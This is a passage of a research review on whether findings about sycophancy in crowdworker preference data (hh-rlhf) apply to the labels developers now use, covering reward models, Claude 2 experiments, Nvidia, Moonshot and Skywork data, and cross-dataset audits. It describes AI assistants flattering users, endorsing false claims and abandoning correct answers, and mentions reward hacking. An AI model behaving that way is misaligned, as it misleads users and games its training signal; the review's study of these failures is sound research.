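# Do sycophancy findings from public crowdworker datasets apply to the preference data AI developers use now?

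## The 2023 finding and what it would take for it to carry over

In research on AI assistants, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. An assistant may endorse a false claim, praise weak work or abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. The usual explanation is that developers train models to produce the kinds of answers people choose when comparing pairs, and people tend to choose answers that agree with them.

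Much of the support for that last step comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper analysed comparisons between answers that crowdworkers (paid online annotators who are not required to have expertise in the subject they judge) had made for the AI company Anthropic, and found that an answer was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that other researchers have since repeated the explanation widely, mostly without testing it again.

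The comparisons come from hh-rlhf, a public dataset that Anthropic collected for a 2022 paper. Developers now also use specialists, written scoring criteria, other AI models and their own users, and they publish little of the data they collect. It is therefore unclear whether the finding holds for production preference data, meaning the comparisons, ratings and scores that developers use to train released models.

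### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training comes after that and uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label indicating which is better.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps. The developer trains a model that can follow instructions, collects preference pairs and fits a reward model to them, and then optimises the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model (Anthropic's papers say "preference model") takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. To fit one, a developer needs an assumption that links numbers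 to choices, and the common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 0.24 gives the leader 56%, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Fitting adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. If labellers favour agreement, the scores will tend to favour it too. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

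Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed that developers can train a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They rewrote the score in the formula in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so training raises the probability of each winner relative to its loser. DPO rests on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and a bias in the labels reaches the model with or without a separate reward model.

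A language model can also do the labelling. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a language model which of two responses better satisfied a written principle, and trained a reward model on its choices mixed with human ones. The language model judged only harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. Preference training of all these kinds is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes as also including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a newer stage of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

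### Who made the labels in hh-rlhf

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the dataset. The researchers recruited US workers with a "Masters" qualification on the task marketplace Mechanical Turk and hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. At one point roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, and the researchers went on to work regularly with a "select" group of around 30. Of the 28 select workers in a demographic survey, 20 had a college or graduate degree. But the researchers had picked them for the quality and variety of their writing and did not screen them on the accuracy of their labels. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

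Each worker chatted with a model about any text-based task, such as a question, an edit or a plan. At every turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more "helpful and honest" one, and the conversation continued from there. Workers therefore judged answers to their own questions. Sharma and colleagues did not use data from a separate task in which workers were asked to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful response. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

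Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful, warned them about invented facts, websites and statistics, and asked them to check claims that looked checkable. Bai and colleagues did not expect much checking in practice, and they noticed that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Any bias towards agreement in the labels therefore arose despite instructions that discouraged rewarding falsehoods.

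The responses came in three batches, almost entirely from models with 52 billion parameters. The first batch has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between responses from a model trained only to imitate an assistant that had been prompted to behave well. The second has 52,000 comparisons, and an early reward model chose each response shown to workers as the best of several samples (most often 16). The last 22,000 comparisons used models already trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated about once a week over five weeks. These models were all weak by 2026 standards, and the written guidance for workers included a warning that the model "often lies".

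### What predicted the workers' choices

Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness data. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, friendlier, more concise, better written or more authoritative. Each comparison was scored +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. The relevant feature here is which response agrees better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user has stated or implied. The researchers merged the separate questions about stated and implied views because the separate estimates were too closely linked to be reliable.

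They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by a weighted sum of the features:

r(A) − r(B) = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is the +1, 0 or −1 comparison for one feature, and each α is that feature's weight, estimated from the workers' choices. The Bayesian part is the starting assumption that every feature is as likely to hurt a response as to help it, which pulls weights with little support in the data towards zero.

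Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest features, but no single feature moved a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A response that differs from its rival only in fitting the user's views would therefore win at most about 56 times in 100. Belief-matching stayed near the top of the ranking when the researchers refitted the model six times, each time without a different sixth of the data, and again with individual features hidden, though authoritativeness ranked higher in some runs. All the features together predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set of 1,000 pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data manages about 72%, so the features seem to capture most of what a model could learn from these labels. Because the 71.3% figure is for all the features combined, it is only weak evidence of how much agreement alone matters.

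Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of winning. People citing the result can easily leave this out, but it changes what the result means. Suppose a user states something false, and one response agrees while the other corrects it. If the responses are otherwise equal, the regression predicts a preference for the falsehood only when the weight on agreement is larger than the weight on truthfulness. Crowdworkers can therefore have a real preference for agreement and still choose the correction most of the time.

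The feature also doesn't capture whether the user was right, because GPT-4 was never asked to judge that. Giving a vegetarian recipe to a user who mentions being vegetarian matches her stated preferences, but it isn't sycophantic. The worry is inappropriate agreement, where the response endorses a claim that needs correction or qualification. Holding truthfulness constant doesn't isolate that case, since two recipes can be equally truthful while only one suits a vegetarian. The 6 points are therefore an upper limit on a mixture of good service and flattery in unknown proportions. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later graded hh-rlhf with a tool that does assess the user's claims, and again found a modest lean towards agreeable responses.

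### The Claude 2 reward model

The same paper's evidence about a production system gets less attention than its regression. Sharma and colleagues had access to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, released in 2023. Anthropic had fitted that reward model to human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The training data included the hh-rlhf comparisons, but Anthropic did not release the full set, so outsiders cannot check which labels produced which behaviour.

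In one test the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The sycophantic reply usually scored lower than a correction that also explained the user's mistake, but it scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions (those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true). Both percentages come from something closer to a stress test than a survey, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each sycophantic reply and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. This made the flattery about as persuasive as they could make it. They also asked crowdworkers, five per pair and without internet access, to compare the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. The workers tended to choose the corrections,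 but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers also tested what happens when a system optimises against this reward model. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With N up to 32, this made the selected responses less sycophantic on two measures: giving in to a wrong answer suggested by the user and repeating a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, by contrast, the model became more likely to repeat poem misattributions and to praise a text more when the user said they liked it. The researchers also tried adding a short exchange before the conversation in which the user asks for the truth above all. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic responses, which suggests that its scores could distinguish sycophantic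 responses from truthful ones but by default gave that difference too little weight.

In 2023, at least one production reward model, trained on a mix of human and AI labels, sometimes scored flattery above truth, which is some evidence that the finding carries over. But the model came from the same company and period as hh-rlhf and was trained partly on that dataset, so it can hardly count as an independent replication.

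### What may have changed since

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a preference rate depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what judgement the protocol calls for. It helps to separate five influences on the rate: the prompts, the candidate responses, the annotators, their instructions, and the way the developer combines the labels. Developers have disclosed only partial information about any of these, so what follows discusses what could have changed and in which direction.

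A response can only win a comparison by agreeing with the user if the user has revealed a view. The crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf chose their own tasks. A developer who now relies heavily on code and mathematics prompts has fewer pairs in which a response could agree with a user's view, and can often check the answers, which should lower the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user. Requests for personal advice probably have the opposite effect, though the evidence is mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of social sycophancy, compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 personal-advice queries from three public datasets. The preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. How often users are right also matters. If most of them are right, agreement will be rewarded because it is usually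 correct, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may still learn to agree more broadly.

The candidate responses may matter more than anything else on the list. In the misconception test, the same reward model went from favouring flattery 95% of the time to usually rejecting it, and the only change was that the correction now came with an explanation. Current models write much better corrections than a 52-billion-parameter model of 2022 could, which should lead labellers to choose the truthful response more often, but they also write more convincing falsehoods. Where both responses get the facts right, the labeller has to choose on some other basis, which may well be tone. Bai and colleagues noticed that their reward models predicted choices less accurately when both responses were of high quality. If warmth or praise often decides such close comparisons, better models could make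 flattery count for more in the labels even as outright falsehoods disappear from them.

The people judging responses have probably changed a good deal. An expert annotator, chosen for education or professional knowledge, should spot false claims that a generalist would miss, at least within the expert's own field. Lack of knowledge is plausibly one limit on annotators' judgment, since crowdworkers without internet access did worst on the hardest misconceptions. It can't be the only one, because an expert may like being agreed with as much as anyone. Ratings from a product's own users carry a different risk. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally. The hh-rlhf workers also wrote their own prompts, but they were doing a job, and a person asking about a real quarrel with a sister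 has more to lose from an unwelcome answer. Sharma and colleagues used third parties with no stake in the matter for the misconception test, expecting this to make the feedback more reliable. AI labellers have no personal stake either, but they have been through preference training themselves and may have learned a preference for agreement from earlier labels.

Instructions have likely become longer and more specific since 2022, when Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. A rubric, or written set of scoring criteria, can include an explicit penalty for sycophancy. It can also reward empathy and support without setting limits on them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics stressing such values modestly raised inappropriate agreement in a small model. The wording presumably matters more with an AI labeller, which applies the same text to every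 pair and has no Slack channel for raising awkward cases, as Anthropic's workers had.

Finally, developers combine labels in different ways. In hh-rlhf, the choice of the one worker in the conversation normally settled each comparison. A vote among several annotators reduces random error but amplifies a preference they share. If each of five annotators independently picks the more agreeable response 56% of the time, the majority picks it 61% of the time. Voting therefore helps when most annotators recognise the truth, but it makes flattery more likely to win when most of them enjoy it. The effects of other choices are harder to predict. Discarding weak preferences, as Anthropic did, would hide a taste for agreement that mainly affects close calls but magnify one that people feel strongly. Mixing preference scores with automatic checks of correctness should lower the reward for endorsing errors,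 but only on prompts where such checks exist.

These changes can offset one another. A developer might hire physicians to label medical questions, which would lower the reward for agreement, and also start training on thumbs-up ratings, which would raise it. We can therefore conclude very little from a company's move to expert data without knowing what other data it trains on.

### Direction, size and effect on the model

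People who ask whether the 2023 finding "still applies" may have any of three claims in mind, each of which can hold or fail independently. The first is that labellers favour the more agreeable response, other things being equal. The second concerns the size of that preference, which in hh-rlhf was at most about 6 points. The third, which matters most to users, is that training on such labels makes the assistant more sycophantic than it would otherwise be.

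The direction of the 2023 finding is the part most likely to carry over, if only because any net preference for agreement, however slight, would satisfy it. The narrower claim worth testing is that the more agreeable response still wins too often when the user is wrong. A dataset could easily show a net preference for agreement without showing this.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because all five factors above influence it. It also depends on how it is measured. The regression estimates how much agreement adds to a response's chance of being preferred when the other features are held equal. Later studies more often report an agreeability gap, which is how often the preferred response is the more agreeable one minus how often it is the less agreeable one. If the responses in every pair differed only in agreeableness, a 56% win rate would appear as a gap of 12 points.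 Real datasets contain many pairs in which neither response is more agreeable, and those shrink the gap even if annotators' preferences are the same. The gap also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany agreement, such as politeness or fluency. Figures from two datasets are comparable only if they were measured in the same way.

For the effect on the model there is now some theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the reward and β the strength of optimisation. Consider prompts in which the user is wrong, and let p be the probability that the model agrees before preference training begins. When β is small, the change in that probability is approximately

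β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The labels enter through the last term only. The strength of optimisation and the model's own starting habits count just as much. To see how much, take the simplest case, in which every agreeing response scores exactly 0.24 higher than every correcting one. That is the lead which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.24β), which for two illustrative strengths gives:

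| Agreement with false claims before preference training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 37% |
| 50% | 56% | 92% |

These values of β are not estimates for any real product. But depending on β, the same labels can evidently leave a model almost unchanged or change it greatly. A model that is confident of the facts whatever the user says has a p close to zero, so training has little to amplify.

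Even the direction of the preference can change between the labels and the trained model. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh a lower average reward for agreement, so a reward model that favours correction on the whole can still push a model towards flattery. The direction also varied with the procedure in the Claude 2 experiments, where misattribution of poems fell under best-of-N sampling and rose during reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. The two runs also differed in their starting models and prompts, so the labels alone did not determine the outcome.

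An assistant's sycophancy may also come from something other than its preference data. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning started, and Yang and colleagues report that three openly documented models were, on average, about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training. So even if production labels have the same bias as hh-rlhf, they might explain only a small part of an assistant's sycophancy.

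## What developers have disclosed about their preference data

AI companies say much more about how they want a model to behave than about the data they train it on. A few have described their labelling in enough detail to compare it with Anthropic's in 2022. In those accounts, AI models make many of the judgements, often by applying written rules, and one company's rules forbid opening an answer with a compliment. It is much harder to find out whether the preferred answer agrees with a user who is wrong or corrects them.

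### Data and intended behaviour

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they make public, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Twelve questions concern how a company acquires its training data, and several of these are closely related to preference data. They cover the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions the company gave the people who made it, and how it pays them. They also cover which products supply user data for training, and the source and purpose of synthetic data. No question mentions preference labels by name.

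On average, the companies earned 31% of the points for data acquisition and 15% for basic properties of the data, such as its size and languages, but 67% for "model behaviour policy". The four questions in that category cover whether a company publishes what its model may and may not do, what kind of response it aims for, the default system prompt and the model's intermediate reasoning.

| Company and model assessed | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Behaviour policy (of 4) |
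|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 | 4 |

All these companies except IBM scored proportionally higher on intended behaviour than on data. This limits what readers can learn about sycophancy from public documents, because a company can sincerely intend its model not to flatter and still train it on labels that reward flattery.

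The Index has no question about sycophancy, so a company's data score doesn't show how much it has disclosed on the subject. Companies also discuss sycophancy elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, has said that it used thumbs-up ratings from users in training GPT-4o, which is more relevant here than details such as a web crawler's name. A company with a perfect score could have named its largest sources of human-made data and published its instructions to labellers without ever counting how often they chose the more agreeable answer.

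The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in openness because Wan and colleagues made many of the 100 questions stricter and replaced others, leaving only nine unchanged. Participation is better evidence of a decline. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 report late.

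Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training data. That explanation fits text copied from the web better than labels a company has paid for. With labels, it seems more likely that companies want to keep their methods from competitors. European rules had made little visible difference by the time of the 2025 scores. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly because they published more on topics such as usage policies.

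### Nvidia's paid annotators

Some developers publish their preference labels. The labels for the fully open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are public, and in 2024 the chip company Nvidia released a set of comparisons along with a reward model and an assistant it had trained with them. The Nvidia set is therefore production preference data that anyone can inspect.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia collected the preference dataset of the same name. The contractor Scale AI gave each pair of responses to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator first rated both responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and wrote down why. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses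 as too bad to compare. Nvidia left out ties so that annotators would look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice, an idea it took partly from Anthropic's 2022 paper and partly from Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2.

Two features of this procedure should make annotators less likely than those for hh-rlhf to prefer a false response because it agrees with the user. Nvidia supplied the prompts, so a response that agreed with the user was less likely to confirm the annotator's own opinions. Annotators also had to rate correctness before they stated a preference, whereas Anthropic's workers made a single overall choice. But none of the five ratings covers flattery or agreement, and a response rated highly for correctness can still contain needless praise.

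Nvidia then combined the separate judgements of each pair into one label. Each judgement was a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Nvidia averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result. It dropped pairs whose three scores were more than two points apart (10% of the pairs) and pairs that averaged out to zero (22% of the remainder). This left 7,118 pairs, compared with about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in hh-rlhf.

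Filtering raised the agreement Wang and colleagues measured between annotators from a weighted kappa of 0.49 for the raw scores to 0.88 for the final set. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Some of the rise is automatic, because the procedure discards scores that disagree. It can also discard the scores of annotators who were right. Suppose three of five annotators mildly prefer a response that agrees with the user and score the pair 1, 1 and 2, while the other two notice that the response is false and score the pair −3. The rule keeps the three similar scores, so the false response is labeled as preferred. The same rule would protect a correction if only two annotators had preferred the false response.

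Even when two responses had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. They may have chosen based on accuracy, style, length or warmth towards the user. Nvidia published the annotators' written reasons, so researchers can at least look for such explanations, which they can't do with hh-rlhf.

The newer labels seem to carry more information about quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests on the hard-chat part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where guessing would get half the pairs right. Reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got no more than 60% right after training on hh-rlhf, but more than 80% after training on the HelpSteer2 ratings, which came from the same annotation project. This is a reason not to assume that findings about hh-rlhf describe newer datasets. It doesn't show that the newer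 labels favour sycophancy less, because annotators can recognise quality in general and still prefer responses that agree with the user.

### Moonshot's rule against compliments

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published rules that an AI labeller applied during training. The labeller was the model being trained, Kimi K2, which was released in July 2025. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model wrote several responses to a prompt. Then, in a role Moonshot calls the critic, it compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranked them. Training pushed the model towards the highest-ranked responses.

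The critic had learned to judge from a mix of public and in-house preference datasets, and Moonshot doesn't describe their labellers. During training, Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, hoping this would also improve its judgement on tasks without them.

Two of the rules directly address flattery. In one of the three general rubrics, Moonshot calls for a neutral, objective tone and tells the critic to check that responses avoid "unwarranted flattery or excessive praise directed at the user or their input". In a separate list of prohibitions, Moonshot states that "Responses must not begin with compliments directed at the user or the question" and gives "Good question!" as an example of such a compliment.

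Both rules are about praise, so a response that endorses a false claim without complimenting the user breaks neither. The other two general rubrics cover clarity and conversational engagement, so none of the three specifically addresses mistaken users. Moonshot does name factuality among the aims of this training, and it used a separate model to check whether the supplied material supported factual statements. That check should catch some false agreement, but it helps little when the user wants an opinion on a business plan or a poem.

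The rubrics may even discourage some useful disagreement. Moonshot acknowledges that they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single decisive answer, and that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. When a user is partly right, a good response usually has to separate what is right from what is wrong. A critic using these rubrics could give a higher score to a response that simply agrees, although it could equally favour one that simply disagrees.

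Moonshot added its list of prohibitions to stop reward hacking, in which a model learns tricks that raise its score without improving its answers. The most likely reason for banning opening compliments is that the critic, or an earlier version of it, had been scoring them highly. If so, an AI labeller favoured flattery, and its developer noticed and tried to correct this.

It is unclear how well the correction worked. Moonshot could make a rubric mandatory, but otherwise the critic weighed the rubrics against its existing preferences, so a strong preference for praise could outweigh a written rule against it. Testing this would require giving the critic pairs of responses that differ only in an opening compliment and counting how often it picks the one with the compliment.

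Moonshot has since extended the method. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate a response against written criteria. Moonshot uses them on the work of coding and search agents as well as chat answers, with different rubrics for different kinds of task so that the model being trained can't learn to exploit a single one. The report calls the standard "Kimi's internal value criteria", and its examples include helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail and strict instruction following. It doesn't list truthfulness or avoiding flattery, but the K2 rules may well still apply. Moonshot introduced a larger model in *Kimi K3* (2026), so the published wording of the K2 rules is now two releases old.

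Other Chinese developers also use rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 alongside Kimi K2, and notes that developers often document these practices only partly. DeepSeek reports using rubrics and a generative reward model on tasks where answers are hard to check. GLM-5's developers describe criteria for chat and role-play that include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. A response can meet these criteria whether or not it contradicts the user.

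### Human and AI labels combined in Skywork-Reward-V2

The Chinese company Skywork AI has described in unusual detail how it extended a small amount of human judgement to a very large dataset. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They selected and corrected 26 million of these and released eight reward models trained on them.

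More than 99% of Skywork's 40 million pairs contain a prompt or a response written by a language model. Preference data can be called "synthetic" because models wrote the text or because they judged it. Models also wrote all the responses in hh-rlhf, but people made every label. For sycophancy, the share of judgements made by AI matters more, and at Skywork that share is also very high. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final 26 million. The true figure may be much lower, because Liu and colleagues put the team's output at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

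Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, did this work. For each pair, a language model first described the task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge it. Annotators then checked this description and made the decision. They could consult search engines and AI models but were responsible for the result, and they had to use a search engine when a pair called for fact-checking. That is much stricter than Anthropic's instructions in 2022 and should help against flattery that depends on a false statement of fact.

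The researchers used these human labels to guide AI labellers through eight rounds. In each round they trained a reward model on the AI-made labels and tested it on the human-made ones. They then looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those on which it had done badly. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the response people had chosen, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was at most

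k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

A pair that the reward model got wrong led to up to eight new pairs, compared with four for a pair it got right with 60% confidence and one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. A group of AI models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude, labelled the new pairs after seeing up to eight similar human-labelled examples. Around a million pairs went through this stage.

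People took no part in labelling the remaining tens of millions. Skywork used two reward models and a set of AI labellers to decide which original labels to keep and which to reverse. One of the reward models had trained only on human-verified labels. In a later check on a random sample, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

Liu and colleagues also relabelled the human-verified pairs by several methods and counted how often each reproduced the original label:

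| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples retrieved for each pair | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who were allowed to use AI models, so the comparison probably favours methods that combine people and AI models. Even so, the labels from AI models working alone differed most from the human labels on subjective pairs, where no fact settles the matter and tone can have more influence. The percentages don't show whether the AI models favoured agreement more or less than the people did.

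Skywork's method can remove random mistakes and the quirks of a single model, but it would also leave a shared taste for flattery largely untouched. It concentrates on cases where the reward model disagrees with people, and no disagreement appears if people and AI labellers both like agreeable answers. The later filtering has the same weakness, because a pair passes when the various judges agree.

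The annotators also gave the least attention to the pairs where such a taste would be hardest to detect. They prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded a pair when they could not decide which response was better. Requests for information and coding help make up 73% of the dataset, and requests for advice make up 11%. But if the 26 million selected pairs have the same mix as the full dataset, close to three million of them still involve requests for advice.

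The researchers tested the finished reward models on seven benchmarks covering human preferences, correctness, safety and resistance to superficial features of style. None specifically tests whether a reward model favours a response because it agrees with a mistaken user. Good results on correctness are only partly reassuring, because in most such tests the user asks a question without proposing a wrong answer that a response could agree with.

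The table sets these disclosures beside what Anthropic described in 2022.

| Data or model | Who or what judges | Human and AI shares | What the instructions say that bears on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf (Anthropic, 2022) | Crowdworkers in conversation with the model | All labels human | Lying isn't helpful; check claims that look checkable |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (Nvidia, 2024) | Three to five Scale AI annotators per pair | All labels human | Rate correctness before stating a preference |
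| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | The model itself, on tasks without checkable answers | AI comparisons; the critic first learned from existing preference data | No opening compliments; avoid flattery and excessive praise |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Fewer than 20 trained annotators, AI models and reward models | People verified under 2% of the final number of pairs | Use a search engine for fact-checking |
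| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, 2026) | Generative reward models, on general tasks | AI scores | "Internal value criteria", with helpfulness and relevance among the examples |

### Old prompts with new labels

Skywork's labels now influence models that other people train. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, uses a Skywork reward model in a stage that targets open-ended quality, where no program can check the answer. Its developers chose an existing reward model over collecting new human labels so that others could reproduce the work. Any bias toward agreement in Skywork's data could therefore carry over to the model they trained.

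The prompts for that stage come from hh-rlhf. The model being trained writes new responses to them, the Skywork reward model scores those responses, and a penalty discourages excessive length. The authors used the crowdworkers' choices only for a separate analysis of datasets, not for this training. Some older human labels may remain in the Skywork reward model's training data, since Skywork started from public data, but they would be mixed with millions of AI judgements.

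A 2026 model trained on hh-rlhf used only the crowdworkers' questions from that dataset. The responses, the judge, the instructions and the way of combining judgements were all different, so the finding of Sharma and colleagues may not apply directly to the model.

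## Audits that apply one measure to several public datasets

Outsiders can't measure sycophancy in companies' private labels, but they can apply the same measure to several public datasets with different annotators and responses. If the preference for agreement were about equally strong in all of them, we could reasonably expect to find it in production data too. If it varies widely, the figure for hh-rlhf applies mainly to that dataset.

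### Checking the user's claim first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta made the most thorough comparison, using a language model as a grader. Unlike GPT-4 in the 2023 regression, this grader first assesses whether the user is right. It labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported by evidence, contested among experts, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable (such as a claim that the user's boss yelled at them today). It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm would result from wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting.

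The grader then rates how a response treats each claim on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The steps in between are soft challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, omissions and implicit validation. In one of the paper's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. A response that mentions "various theories" and calls the science still debated counts as implicit validation, even though it never says the user is right.

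A response's position on this scale is its agreeability score, which doesn't depend on whether the user is right. Inappropriate agreement has a separate yes/no flag, which the grader sets when a response fails to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Sympathy alone doesn't trigger the flag. In another example, a tenant whose daughter fell ill because of mould plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting fake reviews from several accounts. A good response can share the tenant's anger, as long as it doesn't go along with the plan.

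Three authors labelled 299 responses by hand to test the flag and discussed the cases on which they differed. The grader matched the majority on 275, or 92%. It also matched 93% of another 99 labels that five annotators had settled with the authors. In all 24 of its errors on the larger set, the grader flagged agreement that most of the labellers considered acceptable, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is. That matters less when comparing two responses to the same prompt, because the grader applies the same strict standard to both.

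The study's main results depend on the seven-step score, whose accuracy these percentages don't measure. In many of its remaining errors on the 99 examples, the grader confused similar types of response, such as implicit and explicit validation. These errors should rarely change the flag, but they can turn a tie in agreeability into a difference, or the reverse.

### Three datasets, with and without ties

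Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to hh-rlhf and two newer datasets. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public website where visitors ask a question, see two answers (usually from different models) and vote for the better one. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and its creators designed it to study how people's values differ. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 18,060 from hh-rlhf, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. They split each four-way choice into three pairs, matching the winner with each of the other responses.

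| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Preferred response less agreeable | Agreeability gap (points) | Wins for the more agreeable response, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52.5% |

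The gap suggests that hh-rlhf's crowdworkers had a stronger taste for agreement than Chatbot Arena's voters. The last column, which follows from the percentages before it, suggests that they didn't. If t is the share of ties and w is the share of the remaining pairs that the more agreeable response wins, then

gap = (1 − t) × (2w − 1)

The two datasets have almost the same w, so the difference between their gaps comes from t. When one response was more agreeable than the other, both groups chose it about 59% of the time. This is slightly above the figure of about 56% that Sharma and colleagues' regression implies for agreement alone, which is expected because the count doesn't control for other features.

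Ties explain only part of Community Alignment's small gap. With hh-rlhf's tie rate and its own w of 52.5%, Community Alignment's gap would rise from 1.5 to only 3.0 points.

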